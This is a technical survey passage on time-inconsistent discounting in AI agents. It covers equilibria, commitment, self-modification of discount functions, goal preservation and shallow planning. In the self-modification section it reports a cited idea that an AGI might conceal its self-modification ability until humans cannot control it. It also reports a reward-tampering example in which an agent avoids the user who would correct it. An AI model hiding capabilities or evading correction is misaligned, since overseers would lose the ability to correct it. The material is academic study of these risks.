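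Pollak also found a case where sophistication makes no difference. Suppose a consumer has 110 units of food for three days, gets a reward each day equal to the logarithm of what he eats, and discounts hyperbolically with $\kappa = 1$. The best plan on day 1 divides the food in proportion to the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives 60, 30 and 20. On day 2 he has 50 left and divides it in proportion to 1 and 1/2, so he eats 33.3 and leaves 16.7 for day 3.

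A sophisticated consumer foresees that he will eat two thirds of the remainder on day 2. But the logarithm of two thirds of an amount is the logarithm of the amount plus a constant, so this knowledge doesn't affect how much he should leave. So he also eats 60 on day 1, then 33.3 on day 2 and 16.7 on day 3.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such a plan effectively consistent, because a consumer whose preferences never changed could have chosen it. In this example, a consumer with fixed weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 would choose the same three meals.

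In general, no single set of weights can reproduce a sophisticated agent's behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter prove this by putting a random first step before two versions of their earlier example. Each version begins at step 2, where the weights on the remaining steps are 2, 1 and 2. At step 3 the weights on the last two steps are 3 and 1.

| Version | Finish at once | Finish one step later | Continue to the end | The sophisticated agent |
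|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | finishes at once |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | continues to the end |

In version A, the agent would give in to the 3 at its second decision, so it takes the 4. In version B, the temptation is only 1, so the later self would continue and the agent can safely choose the path worth 9.

An agent with one fixed set of weights has no reason to act this way. In both versions it chooses between the reward sequences 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3, and the larger reward of 3 in version A could only make it more willing to continue. Having a better option can leave a sophisticated agent worse off, because a later self may take that option.

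The published proof does not cover weights that rank the two streams exactly equal, such as 3, 3 and 2. An agent with such weights could break the tie differently in the two versions. Lowering the first reward in version A from 4 to 3.9 fixes this. The sophisticated agent still takes that reward, since $2 \cdot 3.9 = 7.8$ is more than the 5 it would otherwise get. To produce both choices, a single set of weights would have to rank 3.9, 0, 0 at least as high as 1, 1, 3, and 1, 1, 3 at least as high as 4, 0, 0, which is impossible unless all the weights are zero.

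### Policies that ignore the date

The equilibria on the staircase depend on the step number. Much of reinforcement learning uses policies that depend only on the current state. With such policies, an equilibrium may have to be random.

Suppose a chore gives the agent a reward of $-10$ on the day it does the chore and $26$ the day after. The agent discounts hyperbolically with $\kappa = 1$.

| Day of the chore | Value today |
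|---|---|
| Today | $-10 + 26/2 = 3$ |
| Tomorrow | $-10/2 + 26/3 \approx 3.67$ |
| In two days | $-10/3 + 26/4 \approx 3.17$ |
| In three days | $-10/4 + 26/5 = 2.7$ |

The naive agent always plans to do the chore tomorrow, so it never does it. Each self prefers a delay of one or two days to doing the chore now, but would rather do it now than wait three days. So a sophisticated agent that can use the date has three equilibria, and in each of them every third self would do the chore.

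If the policy can depend only on whether the chore is done, it is an equilibrium for every self to do the chore with a probability of about 38%. Doing it and waiting are then both worth 3, so no self can gain by changing its action. Always doing the chore and never doing it are not equilibria, because today's self prefers to leave the chore to later selves if they would always do it, and prefers to do it now if they never would.

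Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues prove in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that a randomised equilibrium of this kind exists for general discount functions when there are finitely many states and the largest possible discounted rewards have a finite sum. They add a bonus for randomness to the agent's value, which gives each self a single best response that varies smoothly with the policy of the others. A fixed-point theorem then provides an equilibrium, and they let the bonus shrink to zero. Under geometric discounting, some deterministic policy always does as well as any randomised one.

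### Computing an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't provide an algorithm, because it doesn't identify which truncated games converge. Gan and colleagues give a constructive proof for agents that discount geometrically at every step but with a factor $g(t)$ that changes with age. They assume that $g(t)$ converges to a factor at which all the best fixed policies are equivalent. Only finitely many factors fail this condition, so all selves after some step $T$ agree on what is best. Their algorithm gives those selves a common policy and works backwards through the first $T$ selves. Each of these must evaluate the later actions with its own factor, so the computation grows with $T^2$.

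In one example, the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. The best policy under a constant factor of 0.1 is to stay in the starting state, while under a constant 0.8 it is to accept a reward of 0 now and move to a second state. In equilibrium, the first self takes an immediate reward of 4 and moves to a third state that gives a reward of 3 forever, because it knows that if it stayed, the next self would accept the 0.

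Finding an equilibrium can take very long. Gan and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether a given first action belongs to some equilibrium, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This is true even if the discount factor is constant up to step $T$ and zero afterwards. If $T$ is $2^{100}$, writing it takes only 101 binary digits, but working back through that many selves is infeasible. The problem would no longer be EXPTIME-hard if the description had to be as long as $T$.

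An approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than $\varepsilon$, exists whenever $g(t)$ converges, whatever its limit. To compute one, the paper's algorithm treats the factors as constant once they have almost stopped changing. Ignoring distant rewards would not make the computation easy. Each self would look only a limited distance ahead, but there would still be infinitely many selves, and each one's choice would depend on those after it.

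*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) studies policy iteration, which starts from a guess about the later selves' policy, computes the best response, and uses that response as the next guess. In the chore example, without a bonus for randomness, this procedure cycles, because the best response is to wait if the later selves do the chore and to do it if they wait.

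Cao and Wang prove that, with the bonus, the procedure converges exponentially fast if the discounting is strong enough. Under weak discounting it can still fail to converge. In their two-state example, the equilibrium with the bonus is unique, but the iteration ends up cycling between two policies. A smaller bonus brings the result closer to an equilibrium of the original problem, but the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower, and if the bonus is too small there is no guarantee.

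These algorithms need a model of the environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) is about agents that have to learn the equilibrium by trial and error, and describes progress on this in continuous time as very limited.

### Keeping the first step's weights

Bayraktar and colleagues criticise the reinforcement-learning methods of Fedus and colleagues and of Schultheis and colleagues for computing policies that later selves won't follow. The criticism is fair if each later self restarts the discount curve, but it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps using the weights from its first step, as Schultheis and colleagues' agent does.

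Moghimi and colleagues' fixed-weight agent needs no equilibrium because its preferences stay consistent over time. They compared it with several alternatives on 50 Atari games, training each agent three times per game on 40 million frames.

| Alternative agent | Games in which the fixed-weight agent did better | Mean improvement | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, restarting the curve at every step | 39 of 50 | 39.89% | 18.14% |
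| The same, with elapsed time as an input | 33 of 50 | 15.73% | 8.02% |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 40 of 50 | not reported | 51.3% |
| Geometric, acting on the largest of ten factors | 36 of 50 | not reported | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of fixed weights, because both agents receive the elapsed time. The median improvement is less than half that in the first row, so much of the first row's gain may have come from knowing the elapsed time. Neither geometric agent received this input, so comparisons with them mix its effect with that of the discount function.

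## Incentives to bind or modify the future self

Moghimi and colleagues fixed their agent's weights in advance. If a time-inconsistent agent's designer hasn't done this, the agent may have a reason to do it itself, because it would get more by its present weights if its later selves kept to its plan. Strotz's consumer could bind himself in this way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes the economist David Laibson, who wrote in 1997 that hyperbolic discounting implies a motive to constrain one's own future choices.

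### The price of a commitment

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's later weights will differ from its present ones enough to change what it does.
2. The agent foresees this.
3. It can constrain its later self or alter that self's weights.
4. Doing so costs less than it gains.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best plan by the agent's present weights $d^k$, and let $\pi$ be what the agent will actually do if nothing binds it. The most it should pay for a commitment, in present value, is

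$$V^{\pi^*}_{d^k} - V^{\pi}_{d^k}$$

If the discounting is time-consistent, this difference is zero.

On Monday, the hyperbolic agent from the Monday–Tuesday example values Wednesday's reward of 30 at 10, but it foresees that it will take Tuesday's reward of 16, which it values at 8. It should therefore give up as much as 2 units of present value to secure the later reward. Under Monday's weights, this is equivalent to giving up 2 on Monday, 4 on Tuesday or 6 on Wednesday.

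An agent can sometimes bind its future self without losing any reward. On Tuesday the agent values the early payment at 16 and the later one at 15. If on Monday it agrees to a fine of 2 for taking the early payment, that payment is worth only 14 to it on Tuesday, so it waits and never pays the fine. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), which uses the same Monday–Tuesday numbers, gives the example of promising a roommate \$1,000 if you don't clean your room tomorrow.

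The value of a commitment also depends on what the agent could get without one. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a plan would yield 9 if the later self followed it, but it actually yields 5, so a sophisticated agent takes a sure 8 instead. Binding its later self would raise this to 9, so the agent should give up at most 1 to do so. On the staircase with a two-step window, the value of a binding promise to stop at step 2 depends on the equilibrium. If the agent would otherwise stop at once for 1/2, the promise is worth 1/6 to the first self. In the other equilibrium, the agent stops at step 2 anyway, so the promise is worth nothing.

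A rigid commitment can also prevent the agent from using new information. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of learning on Tuesday that Wednesday's payment isn't coming. A commitment to wait regardless is worth $0.7 \cdot 10 = 7$ on Monday, which is less than the 8 the agent gets without it. If the agent could keep Monday's weights instead of committing to an action, it would wait when the payment was coming and take the 16 when it wasn't, for a value of $0.7 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 8 = 9.4$.

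### Anchoring the discount curve

Miller and Yampolskiy propose a modification of this second kind. Their agent is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can rewrite its own utility function. It starts with the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the delay before a reward, and replaces them with

$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where $m$ is the time since the change.

If the agent makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday $m = 1$. The two payments keep their Monday weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so the agent compares 8 with 10 and waits.

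Since $t + m$ is the time from the change to the reward, the modified agent's hyperbolic weights are fixed to dates. This makes them time-consistent, although they are not geometric. Each day's weight is 1/2 of the previous day's, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on towards 1. The original agent would wait a day only for a reward more than twice as large, whereas the modified agent, ninety-nine days after the change, would wait a day for a reward just over 1% larger.

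*A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012), a LessWrong post, had already suggested that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would anchor its discount curve to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. The agent that learns about an unknown hazard by surviving behaves the same way, but through changes in its beliefs rather than its preferences. Anchoring the curve doesn't make the sum of its weights finite, so a steady income that never ends still has infinite value.

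The agent's choice depends on the date at which it anchors its discount curve. If it makes the change on Tuesday, it anchors the curve there, with weights of 1 and 1/2, and takes the reward of 16. Each self would prefer to anchor the curve at its own date, but the first to do so determines the later choices, because its successors then share its weights.

In a later passage, Miller and Yampolskiy describe the agent as measuring time from its creation instead of from the change. That would also be consistent, but an older agent would have no reason to choose it. At age 100, an unmodified agent gives tomorrow half the weight of today. If it switched to measuring time from its creation, its next self would discount a day's delay by only about 1%, which conflicts with the agent's present weights.

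### Which agents would see a reason to bind themselves

Miller and Yampolskiy expect that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is true of discount functions based on delay, but every function based on date is consistent, so their prediction also requires a reason to expect the AGI to discount by delay.

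An inconsistent agent must also know that it is inconsistent before it has a reason to bind its future self. A naive agent, such as AIXI with a moving horizon, assumes that it will follow its current plan. Suppose an agent with a two-step window can give up 0.01 of reward at the first stair for a device that will make it stop at the second. It predicts that it will stop there anyway and receive 2/3, so it refuses the device as worthless and then waits forever. Repeated failures to stop would not correct this prediction, because the agent derives its later actions by maximisation and not from its past behaviour.

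Even a sophisticated version of AIXI could not rewrite its weights. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist that interacts with its environment from outside, and compares it to a person playing a video game. Percepts can affect AIXI's actions, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. An incentive to bind the later self can therefore appear only as a preference for certain ordinary actions, such as agreeing to the fine or putting the 16 in a box that stays locked until Thursday.

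AIXI also has trouble representing a successor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so the mixture doesn't include a world that contains a second AIXI. For the same reason, it wouldn't include a world in which AIXI builds a modified AIXI to replace itself.

Some variants come closer to meeting the argument's assumptions. Wyeth and Hutter discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, so it could in principle learn that it tends to abandon its plans. In a more extreme model by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation, so the environment could overwrite the agent's discount function. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

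### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent can't find its later self's different choices acceptable, because its utility function already ranks those choices lower. This establishes that the agent would prefer its later self to share its weights, but not that it would pay for the change. They give six reasons why an agent might not make it, at least at first:

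- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
- It may dislike modifying itself, or may be unable to remove one conflict between its goals without giving up something else it values.
- It may have other ways to bind its later self.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer control it.
- Even a few nanoseconds spent on the change may cost too much. An AGI racing to capture the resources of an expanding universe would lose some of them forever with each delay.
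- Relativity may leave it without an absolute measure of elapsed time, which the anchored weights require.

One drastic way for an agent to bind its later self is to reduce that self's intelligence, resources or information so much that it would rather follow its predecessor's instructions than trust its own judgement. Miller and Yampolskiy admit that this is dangerous. It also fails if the later self could face more situations than the earlier one can give instructions for.

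Postponing the change has a drawback that they don't mention, because a later self will start the discount curve from its own date. An agent with a reason to wait would therefore need some temporary commitment to protect its present plans.

The problem of elapsed time doesn't arise for AIXI, which counts its own steps. In the physical world, an agent's later self could use differences in elapsed time to evade the commitment. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a partly constrained self might travel close to the speed of light, or near a black hole, to change how much time has passed for it.

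Trade can also remove the need for any change. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically, whatever its attitude to delay. If Tuesday's self can borrow at 10% a day, Wednesday's 30 is worth about 27 in cash on Tuesday, so it chooses the 30 and borrows against it. It makes the same choice at any daily rate below 87.5%. Borrowing removes the reversal for payments of money, but the agent may still revise its plans for spending the money, and AIXI can't borrow reward unless its environment allows it.

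### Goal preservation

An agent that rewrites its discount function seems to contradict the well-known prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from change. Omohundro's reasoning, given in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is that the best way to maximise a utility function is to keep maximising it rather than another.

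The talk gives three exceptions. The utility function may refer to its own stored form, it may need a lot of storage, or the agent may want to make a threat credible by adding a desire for revenge that its opponent can see. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds the case of agents under pressure, such as one so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. None of these exceptions concerns discounting.

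Miller and Yampolskiy extend the credible-threat case by treating the agent's later selves as other agents, whose behaviour would improve if the agent changed its utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, state the general test that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off by its current one. In the cases they consider, other agents must also be able to at least partly observe the change. Anchoring doesn't need this condition, because Monday's agent alters Tuesday's self directly and doesn't have to convince anyone.

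Whether anchoring conflicts with Omohundro's prediction depends on whether the agent is supposed to preserve its discount formula or the relative weights it gives to particular days. If a hyperbolic agent keeps the formula $1/(1+t)$, the weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday falls from 2/3 on Monday to 1/2 on Tuesday. To keep the ratio at 2/3, the agent has to change the formula. Omohundro's reason for preservation is that future selves should serve present goals, which favours keeping the ratio. Anchoring is then a form of goal preservation, even though it requires the agent to rewrite its own code.

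Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it stops pursuing it. This argument concerns what rationality requires, and it doesn't change the behavior of an agent such as Miller and Yampolskiy's, which by definition takes the action with the highest value under its present weights. That action may be one that protects those weights.

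An agent needs foresight to preserve its goals, just as it does to bind its future self. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that judge the future by their current reward function when that function may change. In its example, an agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects the mistake. An agent that considers how the visit would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Naivety makes the Monday–Tuesday agent lose its preferred payment, but here it leaves the agent open to correction.

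### Proofs that assume a single discount factor

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned Omohundro's claim into a proposition and concluded that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount. His general definition of an agent allows any delay-based weights with a finite sum, including inconsistent ones. For the proof he replaces them with a constant geometric factor $\gamma$, because this gives a simple recursive formula for the value of a policy that can replace itself:

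$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

Here $u(h)$ is the utility of the history $h$, $a'$ is the next action, and $\pi'$ is the policy the agent uses next. Hibbard also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

Suppose switching to some other policy were strictly better than keeping the current one. Then it would also be strictly better after some next percept. Both sides of that comparison contain the same $u(h)$ and factor $\gamma$, which cancel, so the other policy's next choice must be strictly better than the current policy's. This contradicts the definition of the current policy, which always makes the best choice.

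With hyperbolic weights, the cancellation fails. Under Monday's weights, switching to a policy that will wait is an improvement of 2, but under Tuesday's weights, waiting is worth 1 less than taking the 16. Each self chooses correctly by its own weights, so there is no contradiction, and the agent has a reason to modify itself. The cancellation still works for other date-based weights, because both sides then share a positive factor at every step. Hibbard's conclusion about discounting therefore holds for time-consistent agents, which have no reason to change their discounting.

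*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more detailed analysis. Its agents can replace their policy or utility function at any step, and they differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | Gives itself a utility function that is always at its maximum |
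| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to modifying itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will actually have | Its later actions remain optimal by its original utility function |

A hedonistic chess agent that found a command for setting its utility function to a constant 1 would use it and lose interest in chess. A realistic agent would not use the command, because it would foresee winning fewer games afterward. The theorem for realistic agents improves on Hibbard's because it holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

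Everitt and colleagues define total utility as $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} u_t$, where $u_t$ is the utility at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed constant that the agent can't change. If the realistic agent discounted hyperbolically instead, it would have reason to change its utility function. On Monday it could make Tuesday's self count Tuesday's payment at three quarters of its value. Tuesday's self would then value that payment at 12 and the later one at 15, so it would wait. The change serves the agent's Monday preferences, but an agent with a fixed $\gamma$ would gain nothing from it.

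In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak remark that the results of Everitt and colleagues don't depend on temporal discounting, because the utilities can be rescaled. This is right if the weight on each step depends only on the step's date, since the designer can build that weight into the step's utility. But no rescaling can account for weights that change with the date of the decision.

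### Imperfect agents that modify themselves

Tětek and colleagues ask what happens when a self-modifying agent with geometric discounting is slightly less than perfect. Their first case is an agent whose choices at step 1 may cost it up to $\varepsilon$ of value. They prove that by step $t$ its expected loss, compared with keeping its original policy from then on, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

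where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most that any agent could earn. The proof is short. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. Since the agent loses at most $\varepsilon$ by the standards of step 1, $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The agent can thus install a policy that will be disastrous later on, provided the disaster is far enough away to have almost no weight now. An agent that can't modify itself, and is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best, never does worse than that.

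Heavier discounting makes the limit on the loss grow faster. The same proof works for other date-based weights if values are normalised and $\Gamma_t/\Gamma_1$ replaces $\gamma^{t-1}$. Under quadratic discounting, the possible loss grows only in proportion to $t$. The table gives the first step at which the agent could be losing everything, for two sizes of error relative to the highest possible value.

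| Discounting | Error of 1% | Error of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 8 | 15 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 91 | 181 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 460 | 918 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 10,000 |

Making an agent with geometric discounting a hundred times more accurate only about doubles how long the guarantee lasts, whereas with quadratic discounting the guarantee lasts a hundred times longer.

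These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent will do so badly. If the designer cares about the discounted total itself, the late loss hardly matters, since it is worth at most $\varepsilon$ at step 1. The loss is serious if the designer cares about the long run and uses discounting only to make the computation manageable. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a further risk that Wang and colleagues identified in 2025. Changes that improve an agent's expected performance can also damage its ability to learn from later feedback.

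Tětek and colleagues show that other imperfections don't get worse over time in agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor. Such an agent keeps acting on the same mistaken standard and doesn't modify itself in ways that are bad by that standard.

The loss can still be large from the start. Suppose the correct factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.95. It can earn 1 per step for 14 steps and then nothing, or nothing for 14 steps and then 1 per step forever. It chooses the first option because $0.95^{14}$ is just under one half. Under the correct factor, the first option is worth about 13 and the second about 87, out of a possible 100. The loss of 74 is close to the largest that the theorem allows for these two factors.

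## Myopia in planning agents

An agent can neglect the distant future because its discount weights fall so fast that late rewards have almost no weight, or because its search stops at a fixed depth and misses late rewards that have substantial weight. An agent with steep discounting can still do well by its own weights, even if its designer would have preferred different ones. Stopping the search too early makes the agent do badly by its own weights, and more computation could help.

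Heavy discounting and a shallow search can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 5 in ten steps. It may have $\gamma = 0.8$, which makes the later reward worth only 0.54. Or it may have $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the later reward worth 4.5, but search only five steps ahead. Searching twenty steps ahead would change the agent's choice only in the second case.

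### What a fixed search depth costs

Suppose the agent counts only the next $H$ rewards, from step $k$ to step $k+H-1$. The search then ignores the share $\Gamma_{k+H}/\Gamma_k$ of the remaining weight, which is $\gamma^H$ for geometric weights. This share limits how much normalised value the agent loses by committing to the plan that looks best within the window. The truly best plan collects no more than that plan inside the window, and after it at most $\Gamma_{k+H}/\Gamma_k$ more. (An agent that searches again at every step can also lose reward by abandoning its plans, as on the staircase.)

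| Discounting | Share ignored, $H = 10$ | Share ignored, $H = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 60% | 0.6% |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 90% | 37% |
| Quadratic, at step 1 | 9% | 1% |
| Quadratic, at step 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

These are worst cases. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for features of an environment that ensure shallow search loses little reward when the agent's model is exact. One such feature is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If the choice has no effect on them, the current action has no influence on later rewards, and the agent can safely consider only the immediate reward, as Lefebvre and Durand (2024) point out in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*.

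### When a deeper search chooses worse

A deeper search is not always better than a shallow one. Suppose that, without discounting, path A gives rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 over three steps, and path B gives rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.

| Search depth | Total seen on A | Total seen on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | A |

The agent loses 0.9 by searching to depth 2 instead of depth 1. The depth-1 search makes the right choice by luck, since it doesn't reach the reward of 1 that makes A much better. With geometric weights, the same reversal happens for any $\gamma$ above 5/6.

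*How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, defines a planning horizon as a "forecast horizon" if the decision it gives is also optimal in the infinite problem, whatever happens after the horizon ends. This excludes horizons that give the optimal decision only by luck. Every horizon longer than a forecast horizon is also a forecast horizon. For an agent with rewards between 0 and 1, the definition requires the best action to lead every other action by more than later rewards could add to the other action's value.

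With $\gamma = 0.9$, A's lead after three steps is $0.5 - 0.54 + 0.81 = 0.77$. Rewards beyond depth $H$ could add as much as $0.9^H/0.1$ to B's return. Even if the agent finds only zero rewards on both paths after the third step, it has to search 25 steps deep to be sure that A is better.

Game programs can have a similar problem for another reason. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), researchers in the 1980s built artificial games in which deeper minimax search chose worse moves. In 2010 Nau and colleagues found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little resemblance between neighbouring positions, and a coarse evaluation of the final positions. They also found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games. The evaluation at the cut-off contributes to those failures, whereas the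 agent in the two-path example makes no mistake about any reward it sees.

### The AIXIjs experiment

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests three kinds of discounting in AIXIjs, a browser-based platform for simulating small universal agents. The agent, AIμ, knows its environment, so ignorance of the environment could not explain its choices. It approximated expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far.

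At each step the agent could either take a reward of 4, which sent it back to the start, or move one step towards a reward of 1,000. It needed six such moves in a row to get the 1,000, and the first five earned nothing. Over 200 steps, always working towards the large reward earned 33,000, and always taking the small one earned 792.

| Discounting | Values tried | Search depth | Simulations | Exploration constant |
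|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Power | exponent 1.01 | 7 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

A higher exploration constant makes the search try unpromising actions more often. The weights under power discounting shrink as the agent ages, so with the usual constant, exploration would have outweighed the differences in value. Lamont and colleagues therefore lowered the constant and ran more simulations. To compensate for the extra simulations, they reduced the search depth to 7, the smallest depth at which the agent could notice the large reward.

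They also recorded the agent's plan at every step and counted an action as time-inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

With geometric discounting, the agent never acted time-inconsistently. It always took the small reward for $\gamma \leq 0.4$ and always pursued the large one for $\gamma \geq 0.6$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it wavered between the two, which the paper attributes to inaccuracy in the search.

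With hyperbolic discounting, the agent was far-sighted for $\kappa$ below 1.8 and myopic above it. At exactly 1.8 it planned, at every step, to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. It never set off, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. (The full paper prints the direction of $\kappa$ the wrong way round. The Lamont and colleagues conference abstract has it right, since a larger $\kappa$ means more impatience.)

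The power discounter took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then began to collect the large reward, at first pausing to take the small one and finally without pausing. Its total of 15,412 corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. It never acted inconsistently. On their poster, Lamont and colleagues attribute the change around step 100 directly to the growing effective horizon.

These patterns agree with the theory in kind, but the switches come in the wrong places. An exact planner with the same weights would have behaved differently in all three cases:

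- With $\gamma = 0.4$, the large reward is worth $1000 \cdot 0.4^5 \approx 10.2$ at the start, and six small ones are worth 6.6. An exact planner would be far-sighted from about $\gamma = 0.36$.
- With $\kappa = 1.8$, setting off at once is worth $1000/10 = 100$. Taking 4 first and then setting off is worth $4 + 1000/11.8 \approx 89$. An exact planner would start to procrastinate only at a $\kappa$ of about 8.
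- With the power weights, the large reward is worth about 164 at step 1, and small rewards over the whole search window are worth about 10. An exact planner would pursue the large reward from the first step.

So the search itself must have made the agent more myopic than its weights imply. One likely reason is that a random sequence of six actions has only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the large reward, so the search may settle on the small reward before it has found the large one often enough to affect the choice.

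The power discounter also never looked more than seven steps ahead, however long its effective horizon became. As the agent aged, the weights inside that window changed. The weight of a reward five steps away rose from 16% of an immediate reward's weight at step 1 to 95% at step 100.

The experiment shows that an agent with hyperbolic weights can procrastinate forever in a running program, and that one with power weights can become patient without deviating from its plan, but it doesn't show that the weights alone produce either result. It used one environment, one power exponent and an agent with nothing to learn, and only one value of $\kappa$ gave inconsistent behaviour. A better test would make the large reward small enough that exact planning predicts the switch.

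### Why a short horizon can help

An agent with a wrong model can earn more reward by looking less far ahead. Suppose it can take a reward of 0.5 now, or open one of ten doors and perhaps receive 1 at the next step. Each door gives a reward with probability 0.4, but the agent has tried each only twice. There is an 83% chance that at least one door gave a reward both times. If so, an agent that trusts its records will believe that this door always gives a reward, and with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ it will give up the 0.5 for an expected 0.4. With any $\gamma$ below 0.5 it takes the 0.5. After a thousand tries of each door, its estimates would almost always be accurate enough for it to take the 0.5 even with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the low $\gamma$ would have no advantage.

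*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) uses overfitting to explain why an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon. It distinguishes the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which the designer uses to judge the result, from $\gamma$, which the agent uses to plan. With known rewards and $\gamma = 0$, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), whatever the agent believes about the transitions between states. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become optimal under some belief about the transitions, and those that already were remain so. With ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies there are in this set, the more easily errors in the model can make a bad one look best.

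For a model estimated from $n$ observations of each action in each state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The left-hand term is the cost of short-sightedness and vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the cost of trusting the model, and it grows with $\gamma$ but shrinks with more data. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the left-hand term only from 90 to 80, while the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ on the right quadruples.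 The bound is too loose to pick a value of $\gamma$, since no policy can lose more than 100.

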